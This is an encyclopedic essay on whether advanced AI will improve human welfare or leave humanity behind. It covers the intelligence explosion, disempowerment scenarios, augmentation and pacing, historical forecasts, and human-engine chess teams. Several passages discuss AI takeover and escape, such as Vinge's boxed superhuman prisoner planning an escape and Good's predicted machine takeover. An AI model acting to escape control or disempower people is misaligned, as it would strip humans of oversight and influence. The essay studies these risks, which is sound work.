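# Whether advanced AI will raise human welfare or leave humanity behind, and whether people can keep pace

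## What the question asks and how humanity could be left behind

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have debated what would happen if such machines matched and then surpassed people at most mental tasks. Some expect people to live longer, healthier and richer lives, while others expect them to die out or to survive without power, income or much purpose. A common response to the worse outcomes is that people should keep pace with the machines by raising their own mental ability, changing their skills and institutions, or slowing the technology down.

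Whether that is good advice depends partly on whether people are trying to protect how well they live, how much say they have over their future, or both. The two can differ, since a prisoner can be well fed and still have little say over his future.

### How capable the machines would have to be

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Because the comparison leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which an AI system can pass in any of three ways:

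- It could perform every function of human scientists in developing some other technology that then remakes society.
- It could do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, or that earned more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people.
- It could itself be the main driver of the change, as a very advanced system of surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

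A machine could pass without outdoing people at everything. Software that only read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might be enough.

The definition identifies a technology by its effect on society, so it is hard to apply before that effect occurs. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions of the term and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous. Open Philanthropy's Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who encounter the wording misunderstand it.

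Superintelligence is a more demanding notion, meaning a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain of thought. As a rough comparison, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) writes in *The Singularity* that a superintelligence would be at least as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. Machines that took over most office work would transform the economy but still fall well short of superintelligence.

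An intelligence explosion, often called the singularity, is a rapid rise in machine intelligence as each generation of AI designs a better one. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities would start one. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones still. Good concluded that human intelligence would be "left far behind".

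Chalmers separates this from a speed explosion, in which machines become faster without necessarily becoming cleverer. Suppose that machines need two years of their own working time to double their speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings would in theory fit into four years, though physical limits would stop them at some point.

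Good's argument needs a further premise, that improving the designer improves the thing designed at least proportionately. If returns diminish instead, so that a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent and then one of 2.5 per cent, the entire endless series compounds to a gain of only about 21 per cent. Chalmers concedes that diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, and has no decisive answer to it. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on the paper, he counted about fifteen that endorsed the idea of an explosion or were sympathetic to it, and about ten that were sceptical in some degree. He was disappointed that none of them concentrated on the premise about returns, which he thought might largely decide the matter.

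People could fall behind even without an intelligence explosion. If machines reached transformative ability slowly and then stopped improving, they might still displace people from most of the work that now gives them income and influence.

### What would count as a better life

A person's welfare, or well-being, is what is ultimately good for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want or, in more careful versions, what they would want if fully informed. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a life better even for someone who neither enjoys nor wants them.

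In 1974 Robert Nozick devised a case about which these theories disagree. A machine can give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, and you will not know that you are on it. You might believe, for example, that you are writing a great novel. A hedonist has trouble explaining why you should refuse, but a desire theorist can easily explain it, because you wanted to write a novel and on the machine you would not write one. The same disagreement would arise over a society in which AI systems kept everybody comfortable and entertained while doing everything important themselves.

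Some objective-list theorists count autonomy, or living one's own life by one's own considered choices, as part of welfare. If they are right, losing control can lower welfare directly. But autonomy concerns a person's own life. Most people today have almost no effect on the direction of civilisation, and many of them still run their own lives. Humanity could therefore lose collective influence without anyone losing autonomy, though that autonomy may then depend on what someone else allows.

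Even if people agreed on what makes one life go well, they would still have to decide how to combine the welfare of many people into one judgment. Suppose ten people each have an income of 100, and AI raises nine of those incomes to 200 and lowers the tenth to 20. The average income rises to 182, but someone who gives priority to the worst off may still call the change bad.

Advanced AI could also lengthen people's lives or end them, which complicates the sum further. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years on average. If launching the superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*)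 × 1,400 is greater than 40, or *x* is below about 97 per cent. If the new medicine added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would fall to one third.

The arithmetic is correct, but life expectancy is only an average. A 95 per cent risk yields an average of 70 more years per person, well above 40, even though there is a 95 per cent chance that everyone dies immediately. Someone who understands the arithmetic may still reject that gamble because they care more about the next few decades than about years many centuries away, or because they want there to be grandchildren. Bostrom's more elaborate models account for some of this, and discounting distant years tends to lengthen the optimal delay in these models when life after the launch is no better than life before it.

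In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He notes that in 2003, when he also counted every future generation, he reached a very different conclusion: even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, reads the 2026 paper as a case for acceleration, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and says the race to superintelligence puts at risk, among other things, his own chance of reaching 65.

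### Chalmers's four places for humans

Chalmers sees four possible outcomes for people if machines surpass human intelligence. Under extinction, no people remain. Under isolation, people survive but have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world. Under inferiority, people share a world with the machines as the lesser party. Under integration, people become superintelligent themselves. Being left behind means ending up in any of the first three, where inferiority can be in power, income or significance.

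Chalmers ranks the options by self-interest. He considers extinction obviously bad. He thinks many people will find isolation unattractive because it resembles a country shutting itself off from progress elsewhere. Inferiority may be unworkable because the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than people, and it threatens to deprive human lives of significance. He would find it more appealing if the machines cared about human happiness above all else, but he would still much rather be their peer. That leaves integration, either by enhancing the brain or by moving the mind to a computer. It is a hard question whether the original person would survive the move to a computer.

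These reasons vary in strength. The one against isolation is mostly a matter of taste, and Amish communities, which choose to avoid much modern technology, do not seem to share it. The appeal to significance will persuade an objective-list theorist far more than a hedonist. A better reason for ranking inferiority low appears in Chalmers's exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, who had suggested that people could deal with machines through contracts and law, as older generations deal with younger ones. Chalmers answered that people might have too little to offer in exchange, and that much more powerful machines might have little incentive to respect human law. Encounters between invading and indigenous societies give some idea of what can happen when one side is much more powerful. If he is right, people in an inferior position would be safe only as long as the machines happened to have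 suitable values.

The ranking also depends on whose good is at issue. Chalmers distinguishes how good a world would be for a person and those they care about from how good it is, considered neutrally, that such a world exists. Replacing all humans with machines would plausibly be bad for us, but it could be good from the neutral standpoint if more intelligent and complex lives are more valuable. Chalmers does not settle the matter, and a reader who accepted that premise might prefer a world of brilliant successors to one in which humans survive as inferiors. The debate over keeping pace mostly assumes the personal standpoint.

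### Welfare and influence as separate dimensions

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic means of regaining it. They add that people could be disempowered in this way and still be alive and materially prosperous. Under this definition, people can hand tasks to machines without being disempowered, provided they keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

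*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) treats people's influence as something to measure and pursue for its own sake. It proposes that an AI system should aim for a fair distribution of power among people and over time, whatever their goals. People can also lose influence in a single conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a person who values a forest but is short of time, and so asks an AI to draft a public comment on it. If the AI substitutes its own value judgments for the user's, the user loses influence over the outcome even though they can still write a comment themselves.

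With influence defined in this way, welfare can rise or fall whether or not people keep it.

| | Human influence kept | Human influence lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Welfare up** | AI systems find cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Elected governments decide how to share the gains, and can take any task back from the machines. | Everyone receives a generous public income and stays healthy past 100. AI systems direct nearly all investment, and no vote, strike or boycott alters what the economy produces. |
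| **Welfare down** | Governments ban superintelligence for good, and the ban holds. Ageing and disease go on killing people, and an engineered virus spreads that advanced AI could have helped to stop. | AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy. Most households cannot afford food and heating, in an economy whose output grows every year. |

The rich, healthy and powerless people at the top right are the hard case. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call their condition relative disempowerment. The share of national income paid for human work falls towards zero, people live on capital or redistribution, and markets serve human wants less and less. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life declines. A hedonist could reasonably be indifferent to that loss, but should worry about whether the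 comfort would last. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent citizens whose labour it no longer needs, and people without influence can do little if the payments shrink. They may then fall into the bottom right, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment and which includes extinction at its extreme. This is an argument about incentives, and it has not yet been tested in any society.

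Whether welfare falls in the bottom-left cell of the table depends on the baseline. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. If a ban simply let this continue, welfare would stay at today's level, and would be lower only compared with what a successful launch might have brought. The virus in the table pushes welfare below today's level, in line with Bostrom's expectation that dangers from other technologies will grow.

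Chalmers's options do not fit neatly into the table. Inferiority could fall in either right-hand cell. Isolated people might govern their own enclave well but have no say over anything outside it.

### Three ways of keeping pace

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap, *G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*), where *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) is what AI systems can do at time *t* and *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*) is society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the formula is shorthand, but it shows that a change in either one can narrow the gap. It also implies that keeping pace may not be enough, because a gap that has stopped growing may already be dangerous.

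Augmentation means raising human mental ability with tools, implants, genetic changes or other technology. Merging is its extreme form, in which human minds and AI act as one system. Augmentation succeeds if the people who undergo it can still understand, contribute to and overrule the work of the best AI systems, and if they remain the same people. It would also have to reach most people, or the rest would fall behind augmented humans instead of machines.

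Adaptation means changing skills, jobs, laws and institutions to live well with AI, without changing human bodies. People can adapt without matching AI's abilities, just as pavements, speed limits and driving tests help protect pedestrians who cannot outrun cars. Adaptation succeeds if ordinary people live better than before and can still change course when an arrangement goes wrong (the top left of the table).

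Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development so that safety work and society can keep up. It succeeds if the delay adds enough safety to outweigh the deaths and lost benefits that come with waiting. In Bostrom's model, the longest waits make sense when safety research moves fairly slowly. If it moves fast, a short wait is enough, and if it barely moves, waiting usually achieves little. Chalmers sketched an early version of pacing in 2010, a "cautious intelligence explosion" in which designers give the first advanced systems a strong aversion to building successors, so that people can study each generation before allowing the next. He doubted that competitors would accept such limits. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might try to prevent people from creating such machines, the consensus was that it would not,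 because a foreign power would then be more likely to build them first.

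## From machine succession to proposals for merging, 1863 to 2008

The fear that machines will overtake people is older than the computer. Less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, asked in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper what sort of creature would succeed humanity as master of the earth. In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), he answered that people were building their own successors.

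Butler argued that machines were developing faster than plants and animals had. Machinery had already advanced from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship afloat. People do for machines what natural selection does for animals, by keeping and copying the useful ones. They were also giving machines the power to regulate themselves, which Butler expected to serve machines as intellect has served people. He concluded that people would become the inferior race over the ages.

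Butler thought that people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off than in their present wild state. The machines would treat them kindly because they would need people to build, feed and repair them. But he admitted that this need would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, and he gave no reason to expect kindness after that. He still ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was already impossible, people were already enslaved.

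The letter is partly a joke, and one step in it is weak. When people select machines, the machines become more useful to people, but they need not come to rule them. Farmers have bred sheep for thousands of years and still control them. Butler needs the further claim that the most useful machines will be the ones that make decisions. In a later essay, *Lucubratio Ebria*, he tried out a very different idea, that tools are extra limbs and make their owners more capable.

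### Machines too fast to correct

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, took up the question in 1951, when a few programmable computers existed. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes his warning that a machine able to think might do so more intelligently than people. Turing thought that humanity should feel greatly humbled even if people could keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

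Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a reason to doubt that an off switch would be enough. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) began with programs for playing checkers. These programs scored possible moves by weighing factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then adjusted the weights to fit earlier games that had ended in a win. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat its programmer. Wiener took this as evidence against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

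Wiener also argued that even if people can understand everything a machine does, they may do so only long after it has finished. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he has no sense of his body's position. Likewise, an operator with a working off switch may not know to use it until it is too late. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted.

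Wiener concluded that people had better be quite sure of the purpose they give to a machine they cannot interrupt, and that their understanding of machines should develop in step with what the machines can do. The second conclusion is an early demand that people keep pace, but it requires them only to understand the machines, not to match their intelligence.

Wiener's argument applies even to stupid machines, provided they are fast. That is a strength, but it also suggests using automatic safeguards instead of making people faster. A fuse, for example, cuts off a current before anyone notices the fault. But it can do this only because an engineer knew beforehand which condition was dangerous, so such safeguards do not solve Wiener's problem for harms that nobody foresaw. Machines that learn their own strategies make such harms more likely.

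### Good's argument for an explosion

I. J. Good worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. He thought that it might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains his better-known version, in which each machine designs a better one. He called the first machine in the series ultraintelligent, meaning that it would far surpass any person, however clever. He added that people would never need to invent anything after it, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

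The argument moves rather quickly from the first machine to the second. Many people would have worked for years on the first ultraintelligent machine, and it could surpass each of them without surpassing all of them together. Suppose that 1,000 engineers take ten years to build it, and that it does the work of ten engineers. Working alone, it would need 1,000 years to build another, but a thousand copies would need only one year. The explosion therefore depends on how many copies people can afford to run and how fast each one works, as well as on how clever the machine is. Good expected computers to have a pulse rate perhaps a million times the brain's, but he did not think this sufficient, and inferred that the machine would also have to do very many things in parallel.

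Good opened the 1965 paper by asserting that human survival depends on the *early* construction of such a machine. But in autobiographical notes from 1998, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover.

### Partnership as an interim stage

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who later directed American government funding for computer research, wanted people and computers to think together. In the spring and summer of 1957 he recorded how he spent the hours he regarded as work. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) reports that he spent about 85 per cent of his thinking time getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how noise affects the intelligibility of speech. No two experimenters had measured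 noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures and then saw the answer in seconds. He was also embarrassed to find that he often chose problems according to how much clerical work they involved.

Licklider studied only himself, and he said that the sample was inadequate. If his figure is roughly right, a computer that did all the preparation instantly would have let him finish in 15 per cent of the time, or nearly seven times as fast. To speed him up further, a computer would have had to take over some of the thinking, which made up the remaining 15 per cent.

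Licklider took the word symbiosis from biology. His example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, whose larvae feed inside the fruit, so neither can live without the other. In his version, people would set the goals, form hypotheses, judge results and handle very unlikely events, while computers would search, calculate, plot and simulate. He contrasted this with systems that were designed to be fully automatic but fell short, leaving human operators mainly the jobs that engineers had failed to automate.

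But he did not expect the partnership to be permanent. To avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. A study group on Air Force research had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. The fig tree is a poor model for the period after that, because machines that outdid the brain at nearly everything would no longer need their partner. He also wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", but did not say what would happen later.

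In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, pointed out that people receive information through limited senses and affect the world only through limited motor channels. What they achieve within those limits depends heavily on tools, language, working methods and training. Engelbart treated the person and these four aids as one system, which designers could improve without altering the brain. The abridged version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), defined augmentation as an increase in a person's ability to approach, understand and solve a complex problem.

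Engelbart illustrated the point by tying a pencil to a brick and trying to write with it. If all pencils were like that, people would write less, and they would probably also think differently, because rough drafts would take too much effort. A word processor should have the opposite effect. He also wanted researchers to build tools for their own use first, so that each improvement would help them make the next, in a feedback loop like Good's but with people as part of it.

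In 1968 Engelbart's group demonstrated the computer mouse, linked documents and shared on-screen editing, all of which hundreds of millions of people now use. Their popularity shows that he was right about what people would find useful, but it is weaker evidence that people now understand complex problems better, which was his aim.

### From partnership to merging

For Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, people would have to leave their bodies in order to keep up. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described intelligent robots as humanity's offspring and was content for them to inherit the future, as some later writers have been. He also imagined an operation for people who wanted to go with them. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that imitates it. By pressing a button, the patient can switch between the tissue and the program.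 When the patient can notice no difference, the surgeon removes the layer and goes on to the next, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer. (The patient's failure to notice a change does not settle whether the same person is there at the end.)

Moravec estimated that this would require about ten trillion calculations per second. He worked out what it would take to imitate the retina and scaled the result up to the whole brain, assuming that the rest of the brain is no harder to imitate, weight for weight, than the retina. At a 1992 workshop, most participants accepted Moravec's view that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought that single neurons might compute far more than generally believed, in which case the computers of the day could be ten billion times too weak.

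The report of that workshop comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. His *Technological Singularity* (1993) described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, or large networks might do so together with their users. People might connect to computers so closely that they count as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the brain.

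Vinge did not think anyone could prevent all four. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban would merely ensure that someone else got there first. He also doubted that people could lock up a superhuman machine and consult it safely. He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned by masters who think a million times more slowly. Each week of the masters' time would give the prisoner about 19,000 years to plan an escape. He thought rules built into the machine would not help much either, since rules strict enough to work would make it less capable, and competition would favour machines without them.

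Vinge thought people could still influence the route, and he argued for intelligence amplification. He thought it would very likely be easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a mind, while building a machine equal to a human being would first require finding out what human beings are. Amplification was also well under way, often without its developers noticing. Vinge claimed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested projects ranging from chess teams that combine people and computers to software that would let a group work as a single organism.

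Vinge's comments on direct links to the brain are more discouraging. He thought a connection of 100 bits per second was feasible and would greatly help some stroke patients. Connecting to the optic nerve might allow about a million bits per second, but would require an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a new fast channel to an adult brain would be harder still. He therefore wondered about connecting the equipment while the brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos. If that is necessary, the closest kind of merging might be open only to people not yet born, and would do little for adults who fear falling behind.

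Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, predicted when people would merge with machines. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, arguing that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicts that machines will pass for human in conversation by 2029 and that microscopic robots in the bloodstream will connect people's brains to computers in the 2030s. By 2045, it predicts, the machine intelligence created each year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Kurzweil expected people to be part of this intelligence, so he did not expect them to be left behind.

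His own figures make that doubtful, because they imply that the biological part of a merged humanity would do almost none of the thinking. People would then have kept up only if that part mattered for some other reason. It might supply the goals, as the writer David Brin suggested. Vinge (2010), in a later talk, *The Technological Singularity*, paraphrased Brin as picturing computers as an extra layer of brain, with desire and the choice of goals left to the organic part. This is close to Licklider's division of labour, but within one person. The small part might still be unable to direct the large one, since Wiener had given reasons to think that a slow controller has trouble with a fast machine.

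### How the dated forecasts fared

Many of these writers gave dates, and a number of those dates have passed.

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A program plays master-level chess (some of Wiener's friends, 1960) | 1970 to 1985 | Belle, a chess machine from Bell Labs, earned the American master title in 1983. |
| A computer recognises about 2,000 clearly spoken words (Licklider, 1960) | About 1965 | Harpy, a Carnegie Mellon system, managed about 1,000 words in 1976. |
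| A network connects computer "thinking centres" to each other and to users (Licklider, 1960) | 1970 to 1975 | The ARPANET, forerunner of the internet, connected its first four sites in 1969. |
| An ultraintelligent machine exists, "more probable than not" (Good, 1965) | 2000 | Nobody built one. |
| A ten-million-dollar computer does ten trillion calculations per second (Moravec, 1988) | 2010 | Virginia Tech's System X did so in 2003 for about five million dollars. |
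| People create most text by dictation (Kurzweil, 1999) | 2009 | Most people still typed. |
| A 1,000-dollar computer matches the brain, at 20 million billion calculations per second (Kurzweil, 1999) | 2019 | A graphics card at about that price fell short by a factor of more than 1,000 in ordinary arithmetic. |
| Greater-than-human intelligence arrives (Vinge, 1993) | 2005 to 2030 | It did not come before 2005. The later limit has not yet passed. |

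The forecasters predicted narrow tasks and large computers better than the arrival of a complete mind or what ordinary people would choose to do with a technology. Moravec's success is less impressive than it looks because System X confirmed his prediction about hardware but not his claim that such hardware matches a brain.

Kurzweil judged 86 per cent of his own predictions for 2009 to be correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged fewer than half of them to be true or mostly true, and gave his 2019 predictions lower marks. Part of the gap comes from vague wording, which lets a generous reader count a prototype as a fulfilled prediction. His forecast that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 looks better. Jones and Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute, three-way conversations took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human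 73 per cent of the time. This result does not win Kurzweil his public bet on the forecast, which requires two-hour interviews.

Good deserves some credit for predictions he did not date. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuits, and today's leading AI systems are very large artificial neural networks. Good (1962) also thought people would be able to program computers in ordinary typed language if and only if machine translation became nearly perfect. Language models have since greatly improved both at about the same time.

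### Three kinds of doubt

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was alarmed by an early copy of Kurzweil's 1999 book. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), he argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology (machinery on the scale of molecules) differ from older dangers because they could copy themselves, so one accident could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. A small group with the right knowledge might also be able to misuse these technologies without the rare materials and large installations that nuclear weapons require. Merging did not reassure him, because he doubted that people who had moved into machines would still be themselves, or even human.

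Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should agree not to develop the most dangerous technologies and should limit their search for certain kinds of knowledge. His main precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons in 1969, which was followed by an international convention in 1972. The precedent only partly supports his case, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly went on making the weapons. Kurzweil replied in 2005 that giving up whole fields would deprive people of cures and push the work underground, where it would be harder to watch. In a talk the same year, Vinge (2005) said there were very good arguments that banning forms of research is futile.

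In 2010 Vinge answered Joy's title by suggesting that the future may need people after all, because disasters can happen to any being and humans would be an all-purpose backup. Like Butler, he was relying on the machines' dependence on people. But a backup does not have to be numerous, prosperous or free, so the argument gives machines little reason to do more than keep some people alive.

Vinge was also unsure about his own proposal. In 1993 he wrote that he had hoped to find amplification clearly safer than AI, but had not. He thought amplifying a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved over millions of years in which losing a competition could be deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign. In 2005 he credited a version of this argument to his friend Mike Gannis, who joked that the only person he would trust to become a god first was himself.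 To reduce the danger, Vinge suggested encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military research, and spreading the benefits to as many people as possible. By 2010 he thought extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, but that it could come gradually instead.

These suggestions address whose abilities get amplified more than the limits of the human part, which Vinge also acknowledged. He noted that however good the networks become, the human side of a combination of people and networks is still a few billion people, while the machine side has far more room to grow.

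Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded an institute for research on AI safety, doubted that amplification would come in time. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he disputed the idea that starting from a working brain makes it easier to create a greater intelligence. Building a Boeing 747 from scratch is hard, he argued, but it would be harder to enlarge a living bird by stages to the size of a 747 so that it flies as fast as the aircraft and neither dies nor suffers. The brain did not evolve to be modified, and engineers would have to keep the patient alive and sane throughout. Yudkowsky expected AI to surpass people before enhanced humans could. If he is right, unenhanced people will have to make the first such AI safe.

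Vinge thus thinks a working brain gives an engineer most of the solution, while Yudkowsky sees it as a finished product that is very difficult to alter. Yudkowsky's bird analogy is a good argument against an early superhuman brain, but a weaker one against modest improvements, since a bird does not have to become a 747 to fly a little further. In 2005 Vinge had a similarly modest hope that amplification might let researchers keep up as the runaway approached. This could give them some thoughtful control over events, even if it did not slow the runaway down. He saw much less hope in a "hard takeoff", a transition that might be over in fewer than 100 hours.

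## People working with AI against AI alone, 1998 to 2026

If using AI lets people keep pace with it, a person working with an AI system should do better than the same system alone. Licklider expected such partnerships to do better for a while. A pair shows complementarity when it does better than either member alone. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of chess research, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) write this condition as *P*(H + A) > max{*P*(H), *P*(A)}, where *P* is performance, H is the person and A is the AI.

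A person working with AI can outperform a person alone much more easily than they can outperform the AI alone. Someone with a pocket calculator multiplies far better than someone without one, but no better than the calculator. If the pair does better than the person alone but no better than the AI, an employer who cares only about results has no reason to keep the person.

### When overruling a better system helps

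Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A reviewer who would get 70 right by herself checks the answers. She overrules half of the wrong ones, which corrects five, and a tenth of the right ones, which spoils nine. Together they get 86 right, 16 more than she would have gotten alone but four fewer than the system would have gotten without her.

Now keep her judgment the same and change the system.

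| AI alone | Errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| 90 | 5 | 9 | 86 |
| 99 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 89.6 |

She improves the weakest system and harms the other two. If a system is right with probability *a*, and she overrules a share *c* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones, together they are right with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*. They therefore beat the system alone only if *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). Her ratio of *c* to *f* is 5, which is above the 4 she must exceed to help the first system but below the 9 for the second and the 99 for the third.

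To improve on an AI system's answers, a person needs to know where it is likely to go wrong, even if she is less accurate overall. A doctor who reads scans less accurately than the software may still know that a patient moved during the scan. Without that kind of knowledge, she can do no better than accept the system's answers, so she adds nothing.

### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people working with AI. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a chess program, or engine, during the game. He drew a six-game match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with an hour per player for each game, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov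 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. The engines seem to have removed most of his advantage, although six games are too few to be sure.

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which allowed any combination of people and machines. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with chess ratings of 1685 and 1398. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they used three computers and four commercial engines, and some of the grandmasters they faced had ratings 1,000 points higher. In ordinary chess, a player rated that far below an opponent would score about three points in 1,000 games. In a 2010 essay quoted in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, Kasparov explained that the amateurs were better at getting their machines to look deeply into a position, and that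 working well with the machines had mattered more than knowledge of chess.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later, stronger engine to grade 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by computers from the same years. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the engine's preferred move, but they did slightly worse than the computers on average error size. The teams of that period were therefore at least close to the best machines, and perhaps ahead of them, a decade after Deep Blue.

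Teams of humans and chess engines did not keep their advantage over engines playing alone. In a 2017 freestyle chess tournament called the Ultimate Challenge, an engine playing alone finished first and the best human-machine team came third. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the human partner's main job had been to decide which engine to follow when engines disagreed. For years, the engines were too strong for this to help. Newer engines differ enough in design that the choice matters again, but a program now makes it.

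Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, where players may use engines and take days over a move. His *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) describes an earlier game in which the engines of the time recommended a line that won a pawn. Edwards saw that the resulting endgame was a certain draw because his opponent could block the dark squares, and he found a rook move that led to a winning endgame too many moves ahead for the engines to find. He knew a kind of position that the engines misjudged, and the reviewer in the example lacked that kind of knowledge. After engines based on neural networks arrived, strong events began to end without a single win. Edwards took the world title with only two wins, one of them due to an opponent's clerical error.

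All those draws do not prove that the human players contribute nothing, because chess may be a draw when both sides play well enough, and then no partner could turn good play into wins. But Edwards himself thought the main hope left for people was slow manoeuvring in blocked positions.

Some evidence suggests that people can still matter in a different role. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared the same players' results in ordinary chess, in chess with engines, and in tournaments where engines play alone after people have selected and tuned them. Once engines took part, skill at ordinary chess stopped predicting success. Skill at handling engines predicted it instead, and was unrelated or even negatively related to skill at chess. This explains why some teams beat others, but does not show that any team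 beat the best engine available.

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh (2024) found that a weaker partner can in principle still help a superhuman one. He paired a strong chess engine with a program trained to imitate human play, and found that the team could gain a lot by always picking the right partner for each position. He then trained a neural network to choose between them, and it chose better than a chess expert did. The human style of play was still useful in this simulation, but the team did not need a human to supply it or decide when to use it.

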